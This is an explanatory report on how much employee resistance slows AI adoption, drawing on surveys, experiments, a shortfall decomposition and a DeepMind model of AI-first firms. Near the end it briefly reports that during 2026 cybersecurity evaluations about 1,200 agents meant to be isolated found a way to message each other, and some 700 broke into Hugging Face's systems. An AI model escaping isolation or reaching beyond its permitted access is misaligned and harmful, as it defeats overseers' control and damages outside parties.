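A few cases can't show how common this kind of resistance is. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, looked for its effects in data on 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. They reasoned that a new technology with a close predecessor meets more opposition, because it threatens people who make their living from the older one. If lobbies matter, then institutions that make it easier to put up barriers should slow these technologies more than those without a predecessor. Each institution they examined did have a significantly larger effect on technologies with a competing predecessor, and they concluded that lobbies are an important barrier to adoption.

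Resistance is hard to separate from cost. A firm with a good older machine has less to gain from a new one, so the new one will spread slowly even if nobody lobbies against it. Comparing countries with different institutions partly addresses this, because that effect alone would be similar in all of them. But institutions are related to many other things, including national wealth, and firms in poorer countries may keep old equipment longer because they can't afford to replace it. The lobbies could also be the owners of older businesses, so we can't tell from the result how much of the delay came from employees.

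### Where AI may be different

In these cases, workers slowed a technology most clearly when employers depended on them. Sialkot's owners relied on cutters to tell them whether the die worked, and West Coast employers could not use anyone else for dock work. Farmers did not depend on the threshers in this way, and the threshers' riots were mostly over within a year, although the effect on machinery may have lasted for decades. AT&T's operators had a union, but the company could convert one exchange at a time and was already short of staff.

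Paying workers to accept new technology worked in Sialkot and on the West Coast docks. The evidence that competition wears down resistance is weaker. Sialkot's firms sell almost everything they make in competitive export markets, yet most of them didn't adopt a die that would have paid for itself in weeks. New entrants didn't push AT&T to automate quickly either. Some small independent telephone companies adopted Strowger's automatic switch long before AT&T did, but AT&T still took most of a century to finish automating its exchanges.

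Some workers may have more power to resist AI than threshers had to resist the threshing machine. A farmer could buy the machine without asking his threshers to explain their craft, whereas an AI project may need know-how that only a few employees have. But managers can test AI more easily than Sialkot's owners could test the die. A manager who doubts an employee's claim that AI can't write a report can give the same files to an AI agent and read the result. This works only if she can judge the report herself, and in specialised work she often can't.

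AI could also avoid some of the obstacles that delayed AT&T. An agent that can use a firm's existing software doesn't need the equivalent of new telephones and directories. If these obstacles shrink, resistance could account for a larger share of the remaining delay, even if workers resist no more than before. But Feigenbaum and Gross expect that many uses of AI will require firms to redesign work around them, as dial service did.

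Labourers who lived near factory towns could take factory jobs instead. If AI threatens many kinds of office work at once, workers will have fewer safe jobs to move to, which would give them more reason to resist. But the Danish survey found that many workers use AI without encouragement from their employer. Cutters in Sialkot had no reason to adopt the die on their own, because the savings went to their boss.

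## How large is employee resistance beside technical limits and other barriers?

In Sialkot, the cutters' reluctance was the main reason firms didn't use a better die. At AT&T, the operators' objections probably explain little of a delay of almost ninety years. Three kinds of evidence help place AI between these cases. Firms' accounts show which barriers managers notice, but managers may not know why their staff avoid a tool. Comparisons of what AI can do with how much firms use it measure the gap but don't explain it. Experiments can isolate one reason, but only for the people and tasks studied.

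### What firms name as barriers

Firms that don't use AI most often say it doesn't suit their work. The largest source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which added questions about AI between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded, a response rate of around 10 percent. About 56 percent of businesses did not plan to use AI in the next six months, and the Bureau asked them why. In North Carolina, where AI use is close to the national average, the most common reason was that AI was "not applicable" to the business, followed by not knowing what AI can do. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* concludes that relevance and awareness are larger obstacles than cost or technical readiness.

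Central banks have asked similar questions. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports on an August 2026 survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey. Isler and Huettner (2026), in *SORCE Insights*, describe a much smaller Cleveland Fed survey from March 2026, in which only 41 firms answered the questions about barriers. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank paper by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, is the most useful of these sources for judging resistance. It is based on about 6,000 firms in 12 countries, and in December 2025 the researchers asked firms that used AI a little or moderately about barriers, as well as firms without AI. The other surveys put the question to firms without AI, whose staff have no company tool to refuse.

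| Reason | Euro area | New York area | Cleveland area |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't suit the work | 16% | about 50% | 24% |
| Lack of skills | 25% | about 33% | – |
| Privacy, security or ethics | 19% | over 33% | 44% |
| Incompatible systems | 19% | – | – |
| Doubts about accuracy | 13% | over 33% | – |
| Technology not good enough yet | – | about 25% | 24% |
| Cost | 9% | among the lowest | – |
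| Still evaluating AI | – | – | 66% |
| Staff resistance | – | – | – |

A dash means that the researchers reported no figure, not that managers consider resistance unimportant. In the euro area the six shares add up to about 100 percent, so staff resistance was evidently not a possible answer. In Cleveland, 10 percent of the 41 firms, or about four, chose "other", and any firm that blamed its staff would probably have been among them. A manager whose staff refused to use AI may have chosen lack of skills or doubts about accuracy as the nearest answer.

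People do name resistance when a survey lists it. *Prepared Or Unprepared?* (2026) covers 761 health workers in Nigeria. Thirty-eight percent cited staff resistance to change as a barrier to AI. Resistance ranked tenth, behind barriers such as lack of training (85 percent), poor infrastructure (71 percent), cost (61 percent) and unclear regulation (41 percent). Fear of losing one's job ranked fourth, close to cost. Many of these workers lack reliable internet access, so the ranking would probably be different in a richer country. The respondents were also describing themselves and their colleagues, whereas the central banks surveyed managers.

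The shares also depend on which firms researchers ask. Only 25 percent of euro area firms named a lack of skills, but 70 percent of firms that had considered AI and not adopted it did. The second figure comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, as cited by AI World, a website that reports on AI in Europe. Uncertainty about legal consequences came second among those firms, well behind. Firms that have seriously considered AI have already concluded that it could suit them, so they are more likely to mention practical problems.

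A better test of a barrier's importance is whether it is associated with lower adoption. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: what drives adoption in EU countries?*, compared 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. Adoption was lower where more firms reported a lack of data, expertise, compatibility or usefulness. This link grew stronger over time, while the links with cost and with legal, ethical and privacy concerns weakened. They warn that causation could also run the other way, because firms that use more AI may discover more gaps in their skills.

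*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It covers AI's use and effects, so it can't rank barriers. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, and about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Among the executives, 28 percent did not use AI, and average use was only about 1.5 hours a week, compared with about 1.8 hours for US employees who answered the same question.

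Executives have less reason than their staff to fear losing their jobs to AI, since they usually decide how the firm uses it. If fear were the main thing holding employees back, we would expect executives to use AI for many more hours than their staff. The comparison is imperfect because executives spend much of their time in meetings and negotiations, but it suggests that much of the low use comes from something other than fear.

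### What AI can do on real work

AI still does much real work less well than the average worker. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which even leading models could not match the average worker on most tasks. Automating a whole process is harder still, because AI has to do every task in it well enough. Models are improving fast, so the newest ones have probably narrowed the gap.

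An agent can also get the outline of a job right but the details wrong. In tests reported in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi-k2.5 averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps, but it got only about 60 percent of the necessary tool calls (instructions to other software) right. Few scenarios scored highly on every measure. When a simulated user helped, the agent completed more of each job but made more mistakes in its tool calls.

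These results don't measure what share of the economy's tasks AI can do. An analyst might still save a morning by starting from a flawed draft. Earlier tests of AI on real work gave very different results. *The Open Source Economic Index* cites one 2025 test in which AI beat experts more than half the time in certain occupations, and another in which agents could automate less than 3 percent of complex freelance projects. Models have improved a lot since then, but they still have many more chances to fail on a long project than on a single document.

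The consultancy McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, estimates that today's technology could in theory automate more than half of work hours in the US, Europe and Latin America. That estimate leaves out most of the difficulties of using AI at a particular firm, such as checking its output. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), based on 16 interviews at 12 companies, found that people at four of the companies could do more with AI agents in experiments than the company could put into production. Staff had to review the agents' output, which became harder as the volume grew. The researchers recruited through professional networks and mostly reached people who already knew AI well, so hostility to AI is unlikely to explain the problem.

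### How much firms and workers use

Companies have built AI into only a small part of their business. Yu and colleagues used a language model to score what the largest US public companies wrote about AI in their annual filings. In 2025, 11 percent had integrated AI deeply into their business processes and another 10 percent were using it in production, up from a combined 5 percent in 2022. Most of the firms with deep integration were technology companies. Filings cover what matters to investors, so they would leave out uses like an accountant drafting letters with a chatbot.

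Yu and colleagues give three reasons for the slow pace of AI adoption. AI must be accurate enough for each task, firms must reorganise work and skills around it, and caution makes sense while the risks are unclear. Employees could obstruct the reorganisation, but the other two reasons would remain even if every worker cooperated.

Firms that adopt AI tend to use it narrowly. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18 percent of firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. The New York Fed found that among firms with AI, 17 percent of workers used it in the median service firm and 7 percent in the median manufacturer. In McKinsey's survey, only about a quarter of respondents outside a small group of high performers reported redesigning workflows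 around AI.

Workers sometimes adopt AI before their employers do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of US firms, while only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. Some workers therefore use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it, which is hard to explain if staff are the main obstacle. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany, in which 64 percent used AI tools but only 20 percent used them frequently. Workers there take up AI both through their employers and on their own initiative.

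Usage records suggest that AI use grows fast where firms provide a tool. *How Organizations Use AI*, which draws on OpenAI's records, found that ChatGPT generated about seven times as much text for business customers in March 2026 as in June 2025. Among firms that had adopted it by June 2025, the increase was nearly fourfold. Some of this growth could come from longer answers or a few heavy users, and the records cover only firms that chose to buy the product. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior employees, even though AI can often do the routine tasks that junior staff usually handle.

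In most occupations, people still use AI for few of their tasks. Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies conversations with its Claude models by task, estimated in 2025 that in about 4 percent of occupations, people used AI for at least three quarters of the tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index* estimated 0.4 percent, using a smaller and mostly older set of conversations. Both figures probably understate use in late 2026, and neither distinguishes tasks that AI does badly from tasks that workers prefer to keep.

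### What removing resistance could add

Experiments give a rough idea of how much AI use would rise if workers had less reason to hold back. In Almog's experiment, freelancers followed AI advice about 14 percent less often when an evaluator could see them doing it, so hiding this from the evaluator would have raised their AI use by about a sixth. At a firm that used AI for 16 percent of tasks, the same proportional gain would raise that share to just under 19 percent. The gain in an ordinary office could be smaller or larger.

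Studies by Cullen, Li and Li and by Song and colleagues found that people also become less willing to share know-how when AI could learn from it. None of these experiments tested whether people who fear replacement use a good tool less. That is the effect we most want to know about, and Gallup's finding that frequent AI users worry more about displacement suggests it may not be large.

Some employers also hold back on AI investment because they don't know what their competitors are doing. In a randomised trial described by Ferrando and colleagues, researchers told firms how much their domestic competitors had invested in AI. Firms had underestimated the share of competitors investing by about 18 percentage points on average, and those that received the information raised their own planned AI investment rates by nearly 2 percentage points. The trial measured plans, not actual spending.

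### Dividing up the shortfall

One could divide the shortfall in AI use between three causes, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose AI can do 50 percent of tasks, firms deploy it on 40 percent of those, and workers cooperate on 80 percent of the tasks where they have it. Workers then use AI on 16 percent of all tasks (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8).

The other 84 percent is the shortfall. If we divide it by removing tasks one cause at a time, each cause's share depends on the order. If we start with technical limits, they account for 50 points, deployment for 30 and workers for 4, so workers cause about 5 percent of the shortfall. If we start with workers, they account for 20 points, deployment for 48 and technical limits for 16, so the workers' share rises to 24 percent.

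Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount in any order. The natural logarithms of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 are about −0.69, −0.92 and −0.22, which sum to −1.83, the logarithm of 0.16. Dividing each by the total gives 38 percent for technical limits, 50 percent for deployment and 12 percent for cooperation. The table shows how these shares change with the inputs.

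| AI can do | Firms deploy | Workers cooperate | Realised use | Technical limits | Deployment | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 16% | 38% | 50% | 12% |
| 50% | 40% | 95% | 19% | 42% | 55% | 3% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 12% | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 8% | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| 80% | 40% | 80% | 26% | 16% | 67% | 16% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 58% | 40% | 19% | 40% |

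The last three columns show each cause's share of the shortfall, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding. Workers behave the same way in the first and last rows, but their share of the shortfall rises from 12 to 40 percent because the other barriers have shrunk. Full cooperation would raise use by a quarter in both rows, from 16 to 20 percent of tasks in the first and from 58 to 72 percent in the last.

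The evidence somewhat supports a cooperation rate near 80 percent. If 10 percent of workers with access refuse AI outright and the rest skip it on 14 percent of suitable tasks, as Almog's freelancers did, the rate is 0.9 × 0.86, or 77 percent. The 10 percent figure is within the 5 to 20 percent range estimated earlier from surveys. If 5 percent refuse and the rest use AI on every suitable task, the rate is 95 percent. If 20 percent refuse and the rest skip a quarter of suitable tasks, it is 60 percent.

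The deployment figure of 40 percent may be too high. About half of US employees work for an organisation that has integrated AI, and those organisations rarely apply it to everything it can do. Realised use of 16 percent also looks high compared with the 1.8 hours a week that US employees reported using AI, which is less than 5 percent of a 40-hour week. Tasks take less time with AI, so hours of use understate the share of tasks done with it, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference. If deployment is lower, resistance accounts for a smaller part of the shortfall, as the fourth row shows.

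### Why the split is never clean

Poor tools cause some resistance. A lawyer who has caught an AI inventing cases may refuse to try a better version a year later, and her manager will see only her refusal. Suppose better tools alone would have raised the cooperation rate in the first row from 80 to 85 percent. Workers' share of the shortfall would then be about 9 percent instead of 12, and the difference would be due to technical limits.

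Managers can also mistake resistance for a lack of skills. An employee who doesn't want to learn a tool may look the same as one who was never trained, and has good reason to ask for more training. But the euro area survey suggests that most reported skill shortages are real. Among firms with venture capital backing, 39 percent named a lack of skills, the highest share of any ownership type, while only 1 percent named distrust of AI results. People who join such firms are unlikely to be hostile to new technology, yet their employers still can't find enough people with the right skills.

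Attitudes within a team are harder to classify. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026), a case study of one organisation, found that informal opinion leaders often influenced AI adoption more than official guidance did. Staff had AI tools but mostly worked out for themselves how to use them, and some older employees were slow to try the tools without help. A respected sceptic can discourage a team from experimenting, but she has that influence partly because management hasn't offered the team a shared way of working with AI. We could reasonably attribute the team's lower use of AI to the sceptic or to management.

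Firms may also hold off on AI because they expect pushback, and the lost use then counts as a failure to deploy. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey found lower adoption in high-turnover industries in countries with strict rules on hiring and firing. They suggest that such rules make it harder to reorganise the workforce around AI. The finding is more about legal constraints than protest, but workers' political influence helps keep such rules in place. McKinsey also mentions that workers may resist redesigned workflows for fear of losing their jobs, but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

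When employees withhold know-how, the effect looks like a technical limit, because an AI system without that know-how will fail at the task. More invented numbers illustrate how much such hidden effects could matter. Suppose that in the first row firms would have deployed AI on 45 percent of suitable tasks if they hadn't expected opposition. Resistance would then account for 19 percent of the shortfall. If withheld know-how had also reduced what AI could do from 55 to 50 percent of tasks, resistance would account for 24 percent.

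### An estimate, and where it differs

By our judgement from the inputs above, employee resistance probably accounts for about a tenth of the shortfall in AI use in rich economies in 2026, with a plausible range of 3 to 25 percent. Deployment by firms and technical limits are each likely to matter several times as much. The share would reach the upper end only if workers cooperated much less than the surveys suggest or if resistance had a large hidden effect on employers' decisions. The figure is more likely to be in the lower half of the range if we count only refusals that a guarantee of job, pay and standing would end, which excludes habit and ethical objections. The estimate covers only the use of AI, so it leaves out time that workers save with AI and hide from their employers.

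Resistance matters less where AI can do little of the work. In the euro area, 23 percent of construction firms said AI wasn't useful to them. If AI could do only 10 percent of such a firm's tasks, and the other inputs stayed as in the first row, resistance would explain about 6 percent of the shortfall. Among euro area firms generally, about a fifth of those with fewer than 250 employees said AI wasn't useful, compared with 8 percent of larger ones.

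Employee resistance matters more in technology, finance and professional services, where AI can do more of the work and firms have deployed it widely. These sectors are closer to the last row of the table, where employees account for a large share of a smaller shortfall. In the euro area, 23 percent of firms in information technology and research cited distrust of AI results, compared with 13 percent of all firms. Since these firms know the technology well, much of that distrust may be justified. Teams that depend on a few experts and workplaces where a union has a say over new technology may also be more exposed to resistance.

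Seniority may matter within an occupation. Among the Nigerian health workers, fear of displacement increased with experience, from an average agreement score of 2.89 for those with five years of practice or less to 3.67 for those with more than 20. Experienced staff often have the most know-how to withhold and the most influence over colleagues, so their reluctance could harm an employer more than junior staff's would.

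The estimate could also change as workers learn what their employers plan. According to Yotzov and colleagues, US executives expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2 percent over the next three years, while US employees expect it to increase employment at theirs by 0.5 percent. Employees would have more reason to resist if they came to share the executives' view.

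## Can firms do without their employees' cooperation?

When employees resist AI, employers can threaten or pay them to cooperate, or try to get the work and know-how without them. Two disputes in 2026, over a program in China and software at Meta, show how far the second approach can go without employees' consent.

### Copying a colleague

In late March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at an AI laboratory in Shanghai, released colleague.skill, a free program that turns a co-worker's files and chats into an agent skill. According to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026), it imports records from the workplace apps Feishu and DingTalk, and the resulting agent can write weekly reports and review code. Within days nearly 15,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub.

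The program was not a company product, and it may not have been entirely serious. The South China Morning Post reports that Zhou built it on a whim in under four hours, for when a colleague leaves behind a pile of neglected documents. Chen, in *Chinese tech workers are starting to train their AI doubles*, calls it a spoof. Its popularity is better evidence that many people felt anxious or amused than that many firms used it.

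Within a week another developer, Deng Xiaoxian, released anti-distillation.skill. An employee whose manager asks for material to train AI can run her documents through it. The tool replaces the important insights with "correct but useless nonsense" in the company's copy and saves the originals in a private backup. It had more than 4 million views within four days, according to Global Neighbours, but views are weak evidence of how many people sabotaged a document. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers hand over their standard procedures while keeping back the judgement that is hardest to replace.

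A manager could catch a useless document by testing the resulting skill on past cases. If the agent fails where the employee succeeded, the document is missing something, but the manager won't know whether the employee left it out or could never have put it into words.

Chen reports that some Chinese tech workers said their bosses were encouraging them to document their workflows so that AI agents could automate some of their tasks. A software engineer at a cloud provider in Seattle told Caixin that their team's experience had gone into AI skills for reviewing code. A gaming media company in Shandong built an AI clone of an employee who had resigned, with his consent. The clone answers routine questions, organises spreadsheets and sends calendar invitations, but a source at the company said it was not as smart as he was, according to Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*.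 These are single cases, so they don't show how common the practice is.

### Meta's recordings

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that, under its Model Capability Initiative, it was installing software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take some screenshots. The software covered more than 200 applications and websites, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*, and Bosworth told staff there was "no option to opt out". Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that AI models improve by "watching really smart people do things" (Tolomia 2026, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*). He also said that Meta would not use the data to track performance.

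The timing made that hard to believe for people worried about their jobs. On 20 May Meta began laying off 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026) reports that a new team of about 2,000 people would use the recordings to build AI tools. Meta promised that anyone who joined the team would be safe from the layoffs, and told managers that joining was not optional.

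More than 1,000 employees had signed the petition against the recordings by the day the layoffs began. The count passed 1,500 by early June and eventually 1,800, so the layoffs evidently did not deter everyone from signing. But 1,800 people were only about 2 percent of the 78,000 Meta employed before the cuts, although the share was higher among the US staff whose computers had the software.

On 2 June Meta told employees that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It also offered full exemptions to people who regularly handled sensitive information, remote workers with limited bandwidth and people who could not keep their laptops plugged in. The software drained batteries and used a lot of home internet data. Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026) quotes the memo, in which Meta said it remained confident in its privacy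 protections.

On 22 June a Meta engineer warned colleagues that anyone inside the company could open the databases of recordings. Employees posted many critical comments on internal forums, and Meta paused the programme the same day, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. The company said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

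Meta added the pause button after the petition, but it suspended the programme immediately after the security failure. The protest may still have contributed to the suspension, since Meta might have fixed the databases and carried on if staff had not already been angry. In mid-September Business Standard reported that Meta had neither resumed nor cancelled the programme, and that taking part would be optional if it came back. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

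For about two months, Meta collected data from its US staff whether or not they agreed. It mainly wanted to learn how people use menus and keyboard shortcuts, which almost any office worker could have demonstrated, so the case is weaker evidence that a firm can take an expert's judgement without her help.

### What threats can achieve

Many executives say they would punish employees who refuse to use AI. In Writer's survey, 77 percent said they would not consider employees who won't become proficient in AI for promotion or leadership roles. Angelo reports that 60 percent were considering cutting employees who refuse to adopt it. In the headline of its own announcement, Writer describes this as 60 percent of companies that "plan to" lay such people off, but executives who are considering layoffs may never make them.

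The survey has no evidence that threats make people use AI well. It did find that "super-users", the most proficient employees, were about three times as likely as slow adopters to have received both a promotion and a pay rise in the past year. Super-users also reported saving nearly nine hours a week with AI, compared with two for slow adopters. The link with promotions and pay could mean that using AI helps employees advance, or that ambitious employees with good managers both learn new tools early and win promotions.

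Threats also work better on behaviour that a manager can see. Suppose, using invented figures, that an employee would lose $20,000 if her manager caught her resisting. If she refused to use AI, her manager would find out from software logs nine times out of ten, so refusing has an expected cost of $18,000. If she wrote a vague document about her know-how, her manager would catch her only one time in twenty, so the expected cost is $1,000. If she thinks fully documenting her know-how would reduce her future pay by $5,000, she will use the tool and keep the document vague. A mandate can therefore increase recorded AI use without improving an agent skill.

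A threat is also weaker if compliance offers little protection. In the same survey, 69 percent of executives were planning layoffs related to AI. An employee who expects to lose her job either way has little reason to help improve the AI.

Threats may even reduce the benefit of AI. A researcher who studies technology and business argues in Fortune (2026) that layoffs in the name of AI damage employees' feelings about it, and that these feelings are among the strongest predictors of productivity at firms that use AI. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because employees probably also like AI more at firms where it works well. Greenberg's *Not Adopting AI?* reports that May Habib, the chief executive of Writer, calls layoffs "not a viable AI strategy", though her company has an interest in customers keeping staff who will use its software.

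The law in some places limits what firms can threaten employees with. Caixin reports that a Hangzhou court ruled that adopting AI did not justify cutting an employee's pay by 40 percent or dismissing the employee, and awarded the employee 261,000 yuan (about $38,300). A firm in China can still reward people who use AI, but dismissing someone simply because a machine can now do the job would be legally risky.

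### What payment and guarantees would cost

Paying workers to cooperate has a better record than threatening them, since it worked in Sialkot and on the West Coast docks. The closest evidence for AI comes from an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, in which most survey-takers accepted a $10 offer even after learning about AI training.

A job guarantee may be cheaper than it sounds, because people leave firms anyway. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who cost $80,000 each, and AI would let it manage with 90. Cutting ten jobs at once would save $800,000 a year. If the firm promises not to lay anyone off and five people leave each year, it reaches 90 in two years. In the meantime it pays $800,000 for ten person-years of work it doesn't need. The guarantee costs the firm one year of savings, so it would be worth giving if it brought full cooperation more than a year sooner. If only two people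 left each year, it would cost two and a half years of savings. In this example the guarantee suits firms with high turnover, although their employees may value it less.

Employees also have to believe the guarantee. Meta's promise to its new AI team covered one round of layoffs, and the team's job was to build tools that could make later rounds possible. A union contract is more credible because the union can enforce it and bargain again when it expires. But the terms film actors won in 2023 protect workers by limiting what the employer may do. An employer that wants its staff to teach an AI system needs a contract closer to the dock agreement, which paid workers to lift such limits.

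Such a deal could also cover ownership of know-how. Some Chinese experts propose "data dividends" that would give workers a share of the value of their extracted skills, according to Caixin. Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, suggest that companies, unions and workers negotiate how firms use those skills and who benefits. Neither proposal comes with evidence on how much more of their know-how workers would share.

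### Getting know-how from outsiders and old records

A firm can also pay somebody else to teach the AI. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which built its business on collecting workflow data from contractors, according to Platformer. Meta later recorded its own staff anyway. Zuckerberg said it did so because of their ability, but employees also cost nothing extra to record, and their work is closer to what Meta's own agents would have to do.

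Outsiders can teach an AI what is common to an occupation but not what is particular to one firm. A software company that wants an AI to prepare tax returns can hire accountants to show it how, but no outside accountant can explain why one client always gets an extra month to pay. Teaching can also be slow. Xu Kejia, a Stanford student who spent an internship at a Chinese technology company teaching an AI to write animation scripts that felt human, told Caixin that it was often slower than writing them herself.

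Firms can use old records without their employees' cooperation. An employee can run a document through anti-distillation.skill before handing it over, but she can't do the same to five years of chats already on the company's servers. After Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese adviser on university admissions, died, somebody used his books, interviews and other public material to build a skill that answers questions in his voice. Zhang could not refuse, help build the skill or correct it, and Qian and Yu point out that people generally have little ability to correct what such a skill does in their name.

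Skills made from records also go out of date. If a fifth of a job's rules changed every year (an invented figure), only about half of the rules in a skill (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent) would still hold after three years. Somebody has to notice the changes and update the skill, usually an employee who still does the work. Some jobs change much more slowly, so old records are most useful for stable, routine work like the Shandong clone's.

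Employers may need permission to use these records. Song Xiaoran, a lawyer in Beijing, told Caixin that training AI on employee data goes beyond normal personnel management and requires explicit authorisation. This requirement is hard to enforce because an employee would have to prove that the firm trained a model on her data in particular, which is extremely difficult.

### Firms that start with AI

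An AI-first firm avoids most of these problems because it builds its work around AI from the start and so has few employees whose existing jobs are at risk. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) use a mathematical model to study when such firms would displace ordinary ones. They stress that the results are not forecasts.

Their model separates two abilities. Competence is how well a worker or an AI does tasks, and coordination is how well it works with others. Competence raises output at any size of firm, while coordination determines how large a firm can grow before its people get in each other's way. In their numerical example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

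L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

where L is the firm's competence and c is the average coordination of its workers. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When c is below 1, the last term is the growing cost of working together. Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1−c) − 1 workers. Human specialists in the example have a c of 0.75, so their best firm has six people.

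People can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In the example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. L is the harmonic mean of the team's average scores, so a low score pulls it down sharply. Each specialist alone has an L of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each task and has an L of 5. An AI that scores 4 on both tasks would therefore outperform any specialist working alone but not a well-mixed team of the same size.

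The AI can win by coordinating better. The table applies the formula to firms made up only of its copies, assuming that a copy costs the same as a person. A human team of six produces 13.8 per person.

| AI coordination (c) | Best number of copies | Output per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 12.2 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 13.7 |
| 0.90 | 17 | 15.6 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 18.3 |

In the model, firms made up only of AI become cheaper than human ones when c rises just above 0.85, even though the AI has not improved at any task. All the human teams then close at once, and employment of specialists falls from twelve to zero. When c passes 1, firms have no best size, and in a large enough market one AI firm produces almost everything.

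Displacement is gradual when people and AI work in the same firm. Imas and colleagues hold AI coordination at 0.96 and raise the AI's score on both tasks from 3 to 3.4. A mixed firm starts with the equivalent of 4.58 human specialists and gradually replaces them, with none left once the score reaches about 3.3. Employees can slow this change because they still work at the firm while it happens. In the sudden case, the AI belongs to a competitor, and employees who refuse to use AI at work have no direct effect on that competitor.

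Resistance inside ordinary firms could bring the sudden change forward. The researchers include clashing incentives among the limits on human coordination, and a worker who hides know-how to protect her job is an example. They don't calculate this case, but under their formula, if resistance lowered the human teams' coordination from 0.75 to 0.70, their output would fall to 12.6 per person, and the AI firms would win at a coordination of about 0.81 instead of just above 0.85.

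Withholding know-how might also delay the change by keeping the AI less competent. With a competence score of 3.5 instead of 4, the AI would need coordination of about 0.90 to beat the original human teams. Which effect is larger depends on where AI-first firms get their know-how. If they can buy it from outside experts, employees who withhold it mainly hurt their own employer.

Imas and colleagues think current AI falls well short on coordination. They cite tests from 2025 in which systems of several AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing work over or failed to check it properly. On tasks that required step-by-step planning, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent. They also cite an estimate that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents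 would raise output by only 39 to 60 percent. They say the estimate probably understates the value of AI teams, since it leaves out how much faster a team finishes.

Many of these tests used models that are now old, and agents are getting better at coordinating, sometimes in unwelcome ways. During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated on a large scale, although they did not carry out their assigned tasks properly.

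Early data on firms fit the gradual case better. Research cited by Imas and colleagues finds that startups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than comparable startups and have smaller shares of managers and entry-level workers. Other studies find that employment of junior workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 7.7 to 19 percent through reduced hiring, while senior employment has held up. Hiring fewer people gives employers another way to avoid resistance.

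The clearest losses so far are among freelancers. After generative AI arrived, jobs and earnings in affected work fell on online platforms. A freelancer who works alone has no team to make up for her weaknesses, and a client who switches to AI doesn't need her cooperation.

The model leaves out much of what protects ordinary firms. It assumes that anyone can enter a market and win customers as soon as they charge less, but real customers stay with suppliers they trust, and many industries require licences. Imas and colleagues themselves list regulation, limited capacity and long supply contracts among the obstacles to a single giant firm. New entrants also did little to speed up change at AT&T or among Sialkot's established football makers. AI-first firms may therefore take far longer to replace existing ones than a comparison of costs would suggest.

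### What more capable agents still need

It seems natural that employers will need less cooperation as agents improve. Whether that is true depends on what the agents need from staff.

Access for AI agents is the easiest thing for firms to get without employees' cooperation. Managers and a few technicians decide which accounts and files an agent can open, and Meta put its software on employees' laptops without asking them. The Hugging Face break-in gives firms a reason to limit agents' access, but those limits would come from management's caution rather than employee resistance.

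AI does worse on work that depends on context. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which commercial legal AI tools beat practising lawyers on overall research accuracy, 80 to 71 percent, but trailed them by 9 percentage points on questions that needed contextual judgement. In tests on professional work such as banking and law, models scored 67 percent on self-contained tasks and 24 percent on workflows with several steps. Newer models do better, and an agent that can read a firm's whole archive and ask good questions will need less explanation from each person. But it can't read what nobody wrote down, so firms will probably depend longest on employees for unwritten know-how that only a few of them have.

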